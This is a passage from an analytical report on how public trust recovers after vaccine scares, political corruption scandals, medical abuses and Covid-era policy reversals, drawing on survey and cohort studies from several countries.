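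Ellingson and colleagues looked for scares that had disrupted vaccination, so they left out the UK, where a scare had not done so. Their sample therefore cannot show what stops a scare from spreading. They also left out Romania and Côte d'Ivoire because the records were inadequate. People involved in each national programme wrote the case studies, partly from memory, and may give campaigns like their own too much credit. Seven cases chosen and written this way cannot settle whether speed explains the differences in recovery.

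Two of the seven countries had hardly begun vaccinating when their scares occurred, so they have no earlier coverage level to return to. India suspended a trial programme in 2010 after four girls died of causes that investigators later judged unrelated to the vaccine, and it launched a national programme only in February 2026. Mongolia halted its pilot in 2012 after rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and similar opposition returned when it tried again in 2024. Doubts can apparently revive after twelve years in which few people had any reason to think about the vaccine. Coverage in Mongolia's second attempt was 22% at first and 37% by April 2025.

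### Two older scares in Britain

Britain's scare over the whooping cough vaccine lasted much longer. It began in January 1974, when a report on 35 children treated over 11 years at a London hospital linked the vaccine to neurological problems. *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* (Prabhu, 2025) describes the report as small and flawed. In a 1974 parliamentary debate, a speaker claimed that the vaccine had left between 1,000 and 2,000 British children with irreversible brain damage. Coverage in England fell from 79% in 1973 to 31% in 1978, according to *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012* (Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell, 2013). An epidemic from 1977 to 1979 led to an estimated 5,000 hospital admissions and 38 deaths.

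Health officials could not honestly say that the vaccine carried no risk. In 1981, a national study estimated that it caused lasting neurological harm in about 1 in 310,000 previously healthy children, with a plausible range from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 5.3 million. A government advisory committee judged the risk low and outweighed by the benefits, but the High Court did not rule until 1988 that nobody had proved a link with permanent brain damage. Researchers later showed that a rare genetic disorder, Dravet syndrome, could explain such cases.

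According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, coverage was 75% in 1988–89 and 82% in May 1990. The first figure is a recovery share of 92% after about ten years, and the second is a full return to the old level after about twelve. *MMR vaccine and autism* (Bedford and Elliman, 2010) puts the whole recovery at 15 years.

Amirthalingam and colleagues credit several changes for the recovery, including local immunisation coordinators, a publicity campaign in 1985 and payments to general practitioners who reached vaccination targets. Parents had also seen what the disease could do. The payments began in April 1990, and a new schedule that let babies finish their doses by four months of age began that May. According to Hansard, the 82% figure did not yet reflect either change, so neither can explain the return to the 1973 level. They may explain some of the later rise to 92% in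 1992, which might otherwise look like trust growing beyond its old level.

The scare over the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine started with a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. They described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel disease, eight of whom had reportedly developed symptoms soon after vaccination. They wrote that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference one of them recommended separate vaccines given a year apart. Bedford and Elliman argue that journalists then misled parents by giving each side equal coverage, as if the evidence were evenly balanced.

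MMR coverage fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04, a much smaller loss than in the whooping cough vaccine scare of the 1970s. Parents in the 1970s could choose a vaccine that left out the whooping cough component but still protected against other diseases. During the MMR scare, parents who wanted separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines usually had to pay for them privately. How far coverage falls therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on how many people have doubts.

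Coverage had already risen back to 86.5% by early 2009, a recovery share of 54%. In early 2010, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, ruled that three of the researchers had acted improperly, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. Both came too late to have caused the first half of the recovery. More likely causes include the growing evidence that MMR was safe, more sceptical journalism about the supposed link, and a rise in measles cases. Coverage passed its old level in 2012–13, reaching 92.3% (*Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years*, 2013), and peaked at 92.7% the following year, according to NHS statistics.

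This was also a case of spillover. Researchers who had raised doubts about the vaccine behaved improperly, but the public came to rely less on the health service that offered it. Coverage recovered among new toddlers, but Bedford and Elliman estimated in 2010 that hundreds of thousands of older children were still unprotected because of the scare.

### A new decline with different causes

MMR coverage in England has since fallen again, to 87.9% of two-year-olds in 2025–26, according to Health Protection Report's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026). Measured against the level before the Wakefield paper, the recovery share has dropped from more than 100% to 66%. These numbers alone don't show that a third of the damage from 1998 has returned.

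The evidence suggests that the decline in childhood vaccination has other causes. UK Parliament's *No time to lose to reverse the decline in childhood vaccination rates* (2026) summarises a House of Lords committee inquiry, which found that most parents still trust vaccines, although more of them now weigh up the decision instead of accepting vaccination automatically. Many struggle with inflexible appointments and booking systems, and nurses and doctors have less time to talk to them. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one researcher linked 20–33% of the decline in MMR uptake to child poverty. In a separate UK Parliament transcript, another witness called the decline mainly a problem of access and follow-up, but was also arguing for more funding for general practice.

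Different families are also missing the vaccine now. Lübker and Lynge cite British studies in which MMR uptake fell most in wealthy or well-educated areas during the scare, and one that suggested wealthier people returned first. The new decline is worst in poor areas. In the 30 most deprived local authorities, 84.3% of two-year-olds have had a first MMR dose, compared with 91.0% in the 30 least deprived. If renewed fear of the vaccine were the main cause, the pattern would probably be closer to the earlier one. The consequences are serious. The UK lost its measles elimination status in January 2026, and by October it had recorded more than 4,000 cases and three deaths.

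### Higher uptake without more trust

Vaccination coverage can rise while many parents still doubt vaccines. In 2020, two years before Japan resumed its recommendation of the HPV vaccine, the health ministry asked local governments to mail information about the vaccine to eligible families. According to Yagi and colleagues, 1.2% of girls in the last eligible school year got a first dose in the financial year before this change, compared with 9.2% in the next year and 20.3% in the year after that. The ministry's announcement near the end of 2021 that the recommendation would return may have contributed to the last figure. The letters may have reassured some parents, but others probably just learned that their daughters could still get the vaccine for free.

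Denmark also changed its reminders. Parents used to get a letter when a daughter turned 14, but since late 2019 they have received an electronic message when a child turns 12, so some of the rise in coverage since then may come from better reminders. Ireland vaccinates most pupils at school, so parents can agree easily and don't have to book an appointment. These arrangements protect children whether or not they affect trust, but because of them, a return to 89% coverage does not show that 89% of parents are confident.

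Bigaard and Franceschi report that the proportion of Danish parents with doubts about the HPV vaccine fell from 38% before the campaign to 14% in 2019, and the proportion who rejected it completely fell from 16% to 5%. Stated trust and reliance therefore recovered together. Half of the parents who still had doubts worried about serious side effects. The survey figures come from Bigaard, who works for the Danish Cancer Society, one of the campaign's organisers. The article does not describe how the survey was done.

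The Danish scare's effect on other vaccines is also uncertain. Ellingson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it reduced MMR vaccination, while Bigaard and Franceschi say that uptake of vaccines for younger children was unaffected and stayed above 90%. Both could be partly right, since uptake can fall by a few points and still be above 90%.

### When the safety problem is real

Most of these scares were unfounded or involved a risk much smaller than parents feared, but the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia had a real safety problem. The Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren in 2016, and more than 800,000 had received it by November 2017. That month its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine seems to act like a first infection in people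 who have not had one. It still protected those who had already been infected.

The Philippine government suspended its Dengvaxia programme, and many parents blamed the vaccine for children's deaths. Trust in other vaccines fell too. In surveys by Heidi Larson and colleagues, the proportion of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines in general are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, and the proportion who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%. A large measles outbreak followed in 2019, although measles vaccination had already been declining before the suspension. The surveys don't measure how much trust has returned since 2018.

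Parents had good reason to distrust Dengvaxia for a child who had never had dengue, but not to refuse a measles vaccine with a long safety record. To place their trust correctly, they would have had to judge the two vaccines separately and recognize that a manufacturer's mistake did not make every vaccine the health department offered unreliable.

The speed of recovery also depends on whether the problem was real or a false alarm. In the Food Testing Office example, a citizen's confidence took decades to recover from a fraud. If the citizen had learned that the accusation was false, and believed it, confidence would have returned to its old level at once. Investigators cleared the HPV vaccine in every country that Ellingson and colleagues studied, yet in 2024 vaccination rates in Ireland, Japan and Colombia were still well below their old levels. After a true scandal, no investigation can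 remove the reason for doubt, so recovery could easily be slower. But an institution with a real fault can correct it. The World Health Organization, for example, later advised countries to test people for past dengue infection before giving them Dengvaxia. After an unfounded scare, officials have no fault to correct and can only try to persuade people that the vaccine was safe all along.

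## How long scandals mark the people who lived through them

Vaccination coverage can recover because new parents replace those who refused, so a recovery does not show whether anyone who lived through a scandal regained trust. To find that out, researchers have to compare people exposed to a scandal with similar people who were not. Most researchers who have done this studied political corruption, over periods from a few weeks to 25 years.

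### Separating a scandal from the trend

The share of Spaniards who named politicians as the country's main problem rose from 9% in September 2008 to 12% in November 2009 and 30% at the end of 2013, according to *Does Corruption Erode Trust in Government?* (Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro, 2014). By then, newspapers had reported hundreds of local corruption scandals, but Spain had also gone through a severe economic crisis. These percentages cannot show how much of the discontent came from the scandals and how much from the crisis.

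Researchers can avoid this problem with a natural experiment, comparing people who went through the same crisis with and without the scandal. Those without it are the comparison group, like the similar agencies in the Food Testing Office example, so researchers attribute any extra loss of trust in the towns with scandals to the scandals themselves. The estimate is correct only if trust would have changed equally in both groups without the scandals, and critics usually challenge that assumption. The estimate will be too low if bribery in one town also makes people in a neighbouring town without a scandal distrust their own council.

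### The first weeks and months

Sometimes a scandal breaks while a survey is under way, which makes it possible to compare trust before and after. The European Social Survey, which measures attitudes in many countries, was interviewing Spaniards on 31 January 2013, when the newspaper *El País* published secret accounts kept by the treasurer of the governing party. Trust in politicians averaged 2.3 out of 10 among the 230 people interviewed in the days before, and 1.8 among the 1,198 interviewed over the next four weeks. If all interviews up to mid-May are included, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 points and could be due to chance. The effect therefore seems to have faded within months, although 230 people is a small sample for the baseline.

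In a panel study, *How political malpractice affects trust in EU institutions* (2020), Van Elsas, Brosius and colleagues questioned the same 2,153 Dutch adults before and after a minor scandal at the European Commission, the EU's executive. In February 2018, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker promoted his political ally Martin Selmayr twice in one day, making him secretary-general. The press alleged nepotism, and the EU ombudsman later found maladministration.

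The researchers had measured trust in January, before the appointment. They measured it again in March, as newspaper coverage peaked, and in June. The table shows predicted trust in the Commission, on a scale from 1 to 7, for people who had started at the same level.

| Knowledge of the affair | March 2018 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aware | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Somewhat aware | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Never heard of it | 3.6 | 3.4 |

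Trust fell by the same amount in the fully aware group as among people who had never heard of Selmayr, so something other than the scandal caused that decline. The gap between the two groups was about 0.2 points in both months, even though newspapers had mostly dropped the story by the end of April.

The damage was also narrow. Trust in the European Parliament and the Dutch parliament did not differ significantly between people who knew about the affair and people who did not. Trust in the European Parliament seemed to have suffered among respondents who knew little about politics, but only 20 of them were fully aware of the affair.

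Because people were not randomly assigned to hear about Selmayr, other news may have lowered the opinion of the Commission among those who were fully aware of the affair. They read more quality newspapers and online news, and were especially likely to watch a satirical television show that had attacked the appointment. Oddly, people who were somewhat aware trusted the Commission no less than people who had heard nothing. This could mean that only the details of the affair reduced trust, or that people who follow EU politics closely were becoming more critical anyway.

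The average and spread of the answers imply that about 30% of the sample was fully aware of the affair, so it lowered average trust by only about 0.06 points.

Unlike these two studies, *Crisis and Correction* (2025) tested whether a government can win trust back. It used a national face-to-face survey in China in 2018, the year regulators caught a manufacturer falsifying production records for a rabies vaccine and the government then announced measures to correct the problem. The crisis lowered trust in the government everywhere. The correction raised it again in most places, but not in cities that had been through a similar vaccine crisis and correction in 2016.

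The result fits the Bayesian account of trust. When a government first promises reform, citizens may reasonably think that it has changed. If the same failure recurs two years later, they have evidence that the first promise was unreliable, so they discount the second. Trust can therefore appear to recover while people remain harder to win over after the next failure. The cities affected in 2016 may have differed from the others in ways that also made their residents sceptical, and people in an authoritarian state may be guarded when an interviewer asks about the government.

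### Ten years of scandals in Spanish towns

The local scandals in Spain mostly involved bribes for changing land-use plans. During the housing boom, land became much more valuable once a council allowed building on it, and some developers paid politicians to give permission. Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro knew of 557 such scandals between 1999 and 2009. They could not simply compare these municipalities with the rest of Spain, because scandals were more common in places with larger populations, greater ethnic diversity and lower election turnout, all of which may affect trust. They therefore used matching:

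1. They estimated how likely each municipality was to have a scandal, given its population, past turnout, share of right-wing voters, unemployment, income, education, ethnic diversity and divorce rate.
2. They paired each municipality that had a scandal with a scandal-free one that had been about equally likely to have one. In 95% of pairs, the two probabilities differed by less than one percentage point.
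3. They selected 160 municipalities with scandals and their 131 partners, some of which served in more than one pair.
4. In November 2009, they had interviewers ask between 20 and 50 residents of each municipality whether local politicians could be trusted. The interviewers asked about corruption only at the end, so that the word would not influence the answers.

The researchers chose the pairs before the survey, so they could not select them to produce a striking result. They estimated that a scandal moved about 7% of the population from trusting local politicians to distrusting them. The effect was larger among people who did not share the accused party's ideology and among those who relied on the media for local news.

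Matching can only balance characteristics that researchers have measured. Scandal-prone towns might have had some other feature, such as a history of bad government, that lowered trust before any scandal broke. Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro checked for this in towns that were scandal-free in 2009, 42 of which had scandals reported in newspapers between 2010 and 2013. If a hidden feature explained the results, people in these 42 towns should already have been less trusting in 2009, but they were not. However, the check used only 75 towns, so it could have missed a modest difference.

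*Trust no more?* (Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro, 2018) examined how long the damage from local corruption scandals lasted. Residents' perception of corruption in their council gradually returned to its level before the scandal, but their distrust persisted. The loss of trust was about as large in towns where the scandal was years old as in towns where it was recent.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate changes, offers one explanation for why the distrust lasted. It tested whether scandals altered a town's politics and finances, then estimated how much of the lost trust those changes could explain. After a scandal, voters spread their support over more parties, which can make it harder for a council to form a majority or pass a budget. Scandals also strain municipal finances. The analysis attributes about a sixth of the lost trust to political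 fragmentation, a seventh to public finances and a third to the perception of corruption. That perception faded, so the researchers conclude that the political and financial effects made the distrust last.

If they are right, part of the distrust was warranted. Residents were judging a council that had become less effective, and better government might have restored their trust more than further apologies for the bribes. But people who had moved to the town after the scandal, or had been too young to vote at the time, did not trust local politicians significantly less than similar people in scandal-free towns. They lived under the same divided councils and strained budgets, so they should have shared some of the distrust. Memory of the scandal may therefore matter more than the mediation analysis suggests. Distrust could also have contributed to the divided councils, since people who distrust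 politicians are more likely to vote for small parties.

Another weakness of the evidence on duration is that the researchers surveyed each town only once. They compared old scandals in some towns with recent ones in others and did not track changes in anyone's trust. If the older scandals were more serious, or court cases kept them in the news, trust in those towns might have been recovering from a larger loss.

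### A generation of Italian voters

Scandals may affect young adults for longer than anyone else. Psychologists have argued that political attitudes are easiest to change in youth, and first-time voters may be especially impressionable because they are starting to pay attention to politics. Aassve, Daniele and Le Moglie (2018) tested this in *Never Forget the First Time* using Clean Hands, an investigation that exposed systematic bribery in Italian politics between 1992 and 1994. Prosecutors charged about 23% of members of parliament with corruption or related crimes, and the two main governing parties collapsed. At the peak in 1993, the scandal appeared on almost 90% of the front pages of the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*.

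Italy held elections in April 1992, when few people could have foreseen the scale of the scandal, and in March 1994, when it dominated the campaign. Which of the two elections someone first voted in depended mainly on their date of birth. Using a 2017 survey of 1,442 Italians, the researchers compared people born in 1975 and 1976, who turned 18 or 19 in 1994, with everyone else. After allowing for income, education, personality and other differences, the 1975 and 1976 group trusted the government less by 0.84 points out of 10, parliament by 0.49 and civil servants by 0.43.

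They did not trust the police, the media, financial institutions or other people significantly less. Todesco's article from Bocconi University, *Scars Are Forever. Corruption Episodes Haunt Democracies for Decades*, describes trust in all of these as unaffected. That is too strong for financial institutions, where the estimated loss was 0.45 points, as large as for civil servants but less precise. The scandal may also have changed how this group votes, since according to Todesco they were 9% more likely to support populist parties in 2018, mainly the right-wing Lega.

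Surveys from 1996 and 2001 suggest that other young Italians regained trust. Soon after the scandal, people born a few years before or after 1975 and 1976 had also become more sceptical of democratic institutions, but by 2017 only those born in those two years still differed from people close to them in age. However, the earlier surveys had different questions and respondents. The 1996 survey had no question about trust in parliament, and its measure of distrust was agreement that dictatorship is sometimes better than democracy.

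There are several reasons to doubt that first-time voting explains the result:

- People born between April and December 1974 also voted for the first time in 1994, but their trust was normal. People born between April and December 1976 were too young to vote that March, yet they had lost almost as much trust as those who could. Aassve and colleagues suggest that the younger group picked up the distrust from classmates, but that does not explain why the older group escaped it.
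- Only about one respondent in twenty was born in 1975 or 1976. Before statistical adjustment, their trust was significantly lower for the government alone.
- The same people were less satisfied with schools, transport, housing and cultural services, which suggests that they may be more discontented in general. The researchers reply that several other age groups were similarly dissatisfied.
- The Mafia murdered two leading prosecutors in 1992, and Italy was in an economic crisis. Heavier local coverage of these events did not generally go with a larger loss of trust, except for trust in civil servants.

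People born in 1975 and 1976 in six other countries did not show the same distrust, which makes the result more credible. But comparing Italy with those countries also reduces the estimated loss of trust in the government from 0.84 points to 0.32. A lasting effect on some young Italians is plausible, but it is probably smaller than 0.84 points and is not clearly tied to their first vote.

The study also cannot show that older Italians recovered fully. It measures how much less one age group trusts institutions than the others do, so it would not detect a lasting loss of trust that all Italians shared.

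In *Revenge of the experts*, Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2021) looked for a similar effect on trust in scientists by combining a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. People who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted scientists less than others did and were less convinced that scientists' work was beneficial, but they thought no worse of science as an activity. The loss of trust was concentrated among people with little scientific education. People who had lived through an epidemic at that age also had more negative views of vaccines, and their children were less likely to be vaccinated.

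The finding suggests that cohort effects can apply to trust in scientists as well as politicians, and can affect reliance decades later. An epidemic differs from a credibility scandal, though, because scientists may have done nothing wrong. Young people may have blamed them for failures by governments or hospitals, or for a disease nobody could have stopped.

### Abuse and deception in medicine

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. It told the men they were being treated. The study ended after a journalist exposed it in 1972.

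*Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018) estimates how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected the use of medical care by people who had not been in it. The paper compares outcomes before and after the disclosure, between older Black men and other groups, and between places nearer to and further from the victims. Combining these comparisons cancels out changes in medicine that affected all Americans equally or all older Black men equally. After the disclosure, older Black men who lived closer to the victims saw doctors less often, and more of them died. The estimates imply that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, about 35% of the 1980 gap between Black and white men.

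That is a very large effect for a single disclosure, and the estimate is reliable only if nothing else changed specifically for older Black men near Tuskegee. But hospitals in the region had only recently desegregated, new public insurance programmes were expanding, and many workers were leaving farming. If any of these changes helped older Black men less near Tuskegee than elsewhere, the method would count the difference as damage from the scandal. The evidence for lost life expectancy is therefore weaker than the evidence that people avoided doctors.

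In July 2011, the public in Pakistan learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines and the people who gave them. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children old enough to have been vaccinated before the disclosure with younger children, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12–20% more for each standard deviation of additional support for those parties.

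Because the whole country heard the news, the researchers compared districts, measuring how much more vaccination fell where people were more inclined to believe the Taliban. The estimate therefore excludes any decline that all districts shared. It also cannot isolate the effect of the disclosure, because the propaganda arrived at the same time. Taliban threats may have kept some vaccinators away, in which case part of the decline reflects fewer available vaccinations rather than less trust.

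In both cases, unlike the unfounded vaccine scares, the accusation was true. People were right to distrust those responsible, but patients and children were harmed by avoiding doctors and vaccinators who had no part in the deception. Neither study shows whether or when people started relying on them again.

### How a population recovers when people do not

Suppose people keep the level of trust that a scandal left them with. The population's average can then rise only as they die and others grow up. In a simple example, adults are aged 18 to 77, every year of age has the same number of people, and 60% of adults trust an institution. A scandal lowers this to 40% at every age. Each year, one-sixtieth of adults leave the population and the same number turn 18. If 60% of the newcomers trust the institution, then after *t* years:

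average trust = 40 + 20 × (*t* ÷ 60)

The recovery share after *t* years is *t* ÷ 60, so it takes 30 years to regain half the loss. The table compares this with two other possibilities. In one, only people aged 18 to 25 at the time of the scandal stay marked, while everyone else regains trust within a few years. In the other, everyone stays marked and young people also pick up some distrust from their parents, so only 50% of newcomers trust the institution. Recovery shares are in brackets.

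| Years after the scandal | Everyone stays marked | Only those aged 18–25 stay marked | Everyone stays marked, newcomers inherit half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 43% (17%) | 57% (87%) | 42% (8%) |
| 25 | 48% (42%) | 57% (87%) | 44% (21%) |
| 60 | 60% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 50% (50%) |

When only the young stay marked, average trust recovers quickly but then stays just below its old level for about half a century, which a pollster could easily mistake for a complete recovery. When everyone stays marked, the average rises slowly for decades, and a pollster might credit the institution's reforms even though no individual has changed their mind. Following each birth cohort separately makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. If generational replacement alone is responsible, trust within each cohort stays flat while the average rises.

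A town's average trust depends as much on newcomers as on the people who remember the scandal. In the Spanish towns, those who had arrived or grown up after the scandal did not seem to share the distrust, a pattern closer to the first column than the third. Because people move, the population also turns over faster in a town than in a country, so a town's average trust could recover sooner even if nobody who had lived through the scandal forgave the council.

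The Italian results are closer to the middle column, but the affected group is much narrower. Two birth years make up one-thirtieth of the adults in this example. A loss of 0.84 points among them would lower the national average by about 0.03 points out of 10, far too little for a poll to detect.

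## Surveys of trust in scientists and health agencies

National surveys repeated over many years show whether trust in an institution has returned, although they cannot isolate a scandal's effect as well as a comparison of similar towns can. The most detailed series for scientists and health agencies cover the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials changed their advice several times. Two earlier shocks provide a comparison for the pandemic figures.

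### The climate e-mails and Fukushima

In November 2009, hackers published more than 1,000 e-mails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics claimed the e-mails showed scientists manipulating data. British inquiries in 2010 cleared the scientists of dishonesty, although one found that they had not been open enough with people who asked for their data.

In US surveys by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by about eight points between late 2008 and January 2010. Trust in television weather reporters, who were not involved in the e-mail affair, fell by about ten. The researchers later concluded that the affair had reduced trust in scientists mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. The share of Americans who believed that global warming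 was happening fell from 71% to 57% over the same period and was back at 70% by September 2012, a recovery share of 93%. That question measures acceptance of a scientific claim, which may recover even if trust in scientists does not. The recession may also have contributed to the fall, and the economic recovery to the rise.

The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 gave people better reason for doubt. Experts had called Japanese reactors safe, and the plant's operator took two months to confirm that fuel had melted. According to the Japanese government's 2012 white paper on science and technology, between 76% and 85% of people surveyed before the disaster considered what scientists said at least fairly trustworthy. The figure fell to around 65% afterwards and stayed near that level in the following months. The two cases fit the idea that trust returns more easily after a false alarm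 than after a real failure, but the countries, questions and periods differ too much for a firm comparison.

### Three reversals during the pandemic

In late February 2020, the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people from the virus but that health workers needed them. On 3 April, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the public. By then there was more evidence that people without symptoms could infect others, which was a good reason to change the advice. But officials already knew in February that hospitals were short of masks, and masks that protect nurses presumably give shoppers some protection too. Officials weakened a sound argument for saving masks for hospitals by also claiming that masks did not work.

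In April 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Of the nearly seven million people who had received it, six women had developed a rare type of blood clot. Officials did not yet know how many more cases would emerge, and doctors needed to be told that a common treatment for clots could make this type worse. The agencies ended the pause after ten days and added a warning. The pause showed that the agencies were looking for side effects and were willing to disclose them, though it may also have alarmed people.

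The third reversal began with an overstatement. In late March 2021, the CDC's director said that data suggested vaccinated people did not carry the virus. The agency had just published a study of about 4,000 health and other frontline workers, in which two vaccine doses reduced infections by about 90%, so some vaccinated people could still catch the virus and perhaps spread it. The CDC qualified the statement within days. In July, it advised vaccinated people in many areas to wear masks indoors again, after an outbreak in Massachusetts in which about three-quarters of 469 infected residents had been fully vaccinated. Part of this change was an honest response to the new Delta variant, which spread more easily, but the March statement had gone beyond the evidence even before Delta became common.

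According to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024), errors in messages about masks and vaccines had a lasting effect on trust, as did misinformation and the politicisation of policy. The survey dates provide a rough check on this. Pew Research Center recorded its highest confidence in scientists in late April 2020, more than two weeks after the reversal on masks. The reversal therefore did not cause an immediate collapse in confidence, though people may have come to resent it later, when politicians and commentators kept bringing it up.

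### How much confidence in scientists has returned

In April 2020, 87% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024). This share fell to 84% that November, 77% in December 2021 and 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% in October 2024. A Pew researcher quoted in the American Physical Society's APS News (2024) called that rise statistically significant. The next survey, in October 2025, found 77%, which Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* describes as about the same. Confidence had therefore regained 4 of the 14 percentage points it lost between April 2020 and October 2023, a recovery share of 29%.

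The recovery share depends heavily on the starting date. Pew Research Center's *Wave 182* (2026) lists the answers back to 2016, and the table shows the share calculated from four different starting dates.

| Baseline | Confidence at that date | Recovery share by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 76% | 133% |
| January–February 2018 | 79% | 67% |
| January 2019 | 86% | 31% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 29% |

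Trust in scientists has recovered from its decline and is slightly higher than it was in 2016. Some people answered the 2016 survey by post, while the next few surveys were entirely online, which may account for a little of the rise between 2016 and 2019. Most of that rise is hard to explain by the change in method, and it happened before Covid-19 was known.

Public confidence also fell in groups other than scientists. Pew Research Center asks the same question about the military, police officers, religious leaders, school principals, business leaders, journalists and elected officials. Confidence in these seven groups fell by an average of about 11 points between April 2020 and October 2023, compared with 14 for scientists. In October 2025, confidence was still below its April 2020 level, by an average of 8 points for the seven groups and by 10 points for scientists. If confidence in scientists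 would have fallen anyway by as much as the average for the other groups, only about 3 points of the drop by 2023 and 2 points of the drop remaining in 2025 are specific to scientists.

This probably understates the damage. The pandemic affected the comparison groups too, and school principals, who had to manage closures and mask rules, lost 17 points. Anger about lockdowns could have reduced confidence in every authority at once. But the comparison makes it unlikely that scientists' mistakes alone account for the whole 14-point fall.

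Trust also differs widely between the parties, which the national average does not show. The next table combines Pew's figures reported by Pew Research Center, APS News and Axios' *Distrust in scientists rises among both Republicans and Democrats* (2023) with those from October 2025. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| | April 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
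| Republicans | 85% | 61% | 65% | 17% |
| Democrats | 91% | 86% | 90% | 80% |

Democrats' confidence fell only five points, so sampling error could greatly change the share of that loss they recovered. The gap between the parties is more informative, having grown from 6 points to 25 and stayed there. Republicans' confidence had already fallen 22 points by December 2021, according to Pew Research Center, and has changed little since.

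Other differences between groups also depend on party. White adults used to have more confidence in scientists than Black adults did, but that gap largely closed because the share of White Republicans with confidence in scientists fell from 85% to 64%. Black Americans have about as much confidence as they had five years earlier. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of those without a degree. Republicans show no similar difference, so education alone does not seem to protect trust in science.

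### Two separate losses at the CDC

Trust in the CDC fell much more than trust in scientists. In early 2026, KFF's president, Drew Altman, said that 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans had trusted the agency six years earlier (CIDRAP, University of Minnesota, *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*). In a January poll, KFF found that 47% of Americans trusted it (KFF, 2026).

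These two figures come from different questions. KFF asked about information on the new coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines in 2026, and a person who believes the agency's case counts may still doubt its vaccine advice. In July 2026, KFF asked about health information in general and found that 51% trusted the CDC, with no clear change since January. Treating all three figures as one series gives a recovery share of 4 ÷ 38, or 11%, but a change of wording or ordinary sampling error could easily produce those four points.

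Surveys with steadier wording suggest that the CDC lost trust twice, several years apart. The first loss came early in the pandemic. The COVID States Project, run by four US universities, asked people whether they trusted the CDC to do the right thing in handling the outbreak. The *Appendix* from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania shows that this trust fell by nearly 20 points between April 2020 and the end of 2022. The center found little change in its own surveys through the end of 2022, but these began only in April 2021 and so missed the first year. It also asked a different question, about trustworthy information.

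Trust in the CDC's health recommendations then levelled off before falling after spring 2025. According to *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, the share of Americans who trusted them was 74% in February 2022, 78% in November 2023, 77% in spring 2025 and 50% a year later.

Democrats accounted for most of this second fall. Their trust dropped from 92% to 34% in one year, while trust among independents fell from 77% to 47% and trust among Republicans rose slightly, from 63% to 67%. KFF also found that the share of Democrats who trusted the agency on vaccines fell from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. Among Republicans, the share was 43% in January, hardly changed since September 2025.

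The agency's leadership and policy had changed in between. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025, and the CDC's director lost her job that August. In January 2026 the agency cut the number of diseases covered by the routine childhood vaccine schedule from 17 to 11, which Kennedy predicted would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard at least something about the new schedule, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. People are poor judges of what changed their own minds, and most of the decline in Democrats' trust since 2023 came before the new schedule, but these answers match the trend.

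The second fall in trust is better described as a new shock to the CDC, which had only partly recovered from the pandemic, than as a failed recovery. The losses were largest among people who had trusted the agency throughout the pandemic. If the earlier damage had resurfaced, they should have been largest among Republicans, who had lost trust the first time.

The polls differ on which party now trusts the CDC more. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 67% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted the agency's recommendations. In KFF's July poll, 58% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans trusted it to provide reliable health information. The agency's leaders control its recommendations, but a Democrat might still expect reliable information from its laboratories and statisticians. If that explains the difference, a single percentage for "trust in the CDC" combines opinions about two different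 things.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* found that Americans surveyed in February 2026 had significantly more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports that 77% were confident in the American Academy of Pediatrics' public health recommendations. On vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, people preferred the Academy's advice to the CDC's by nearly four to one.

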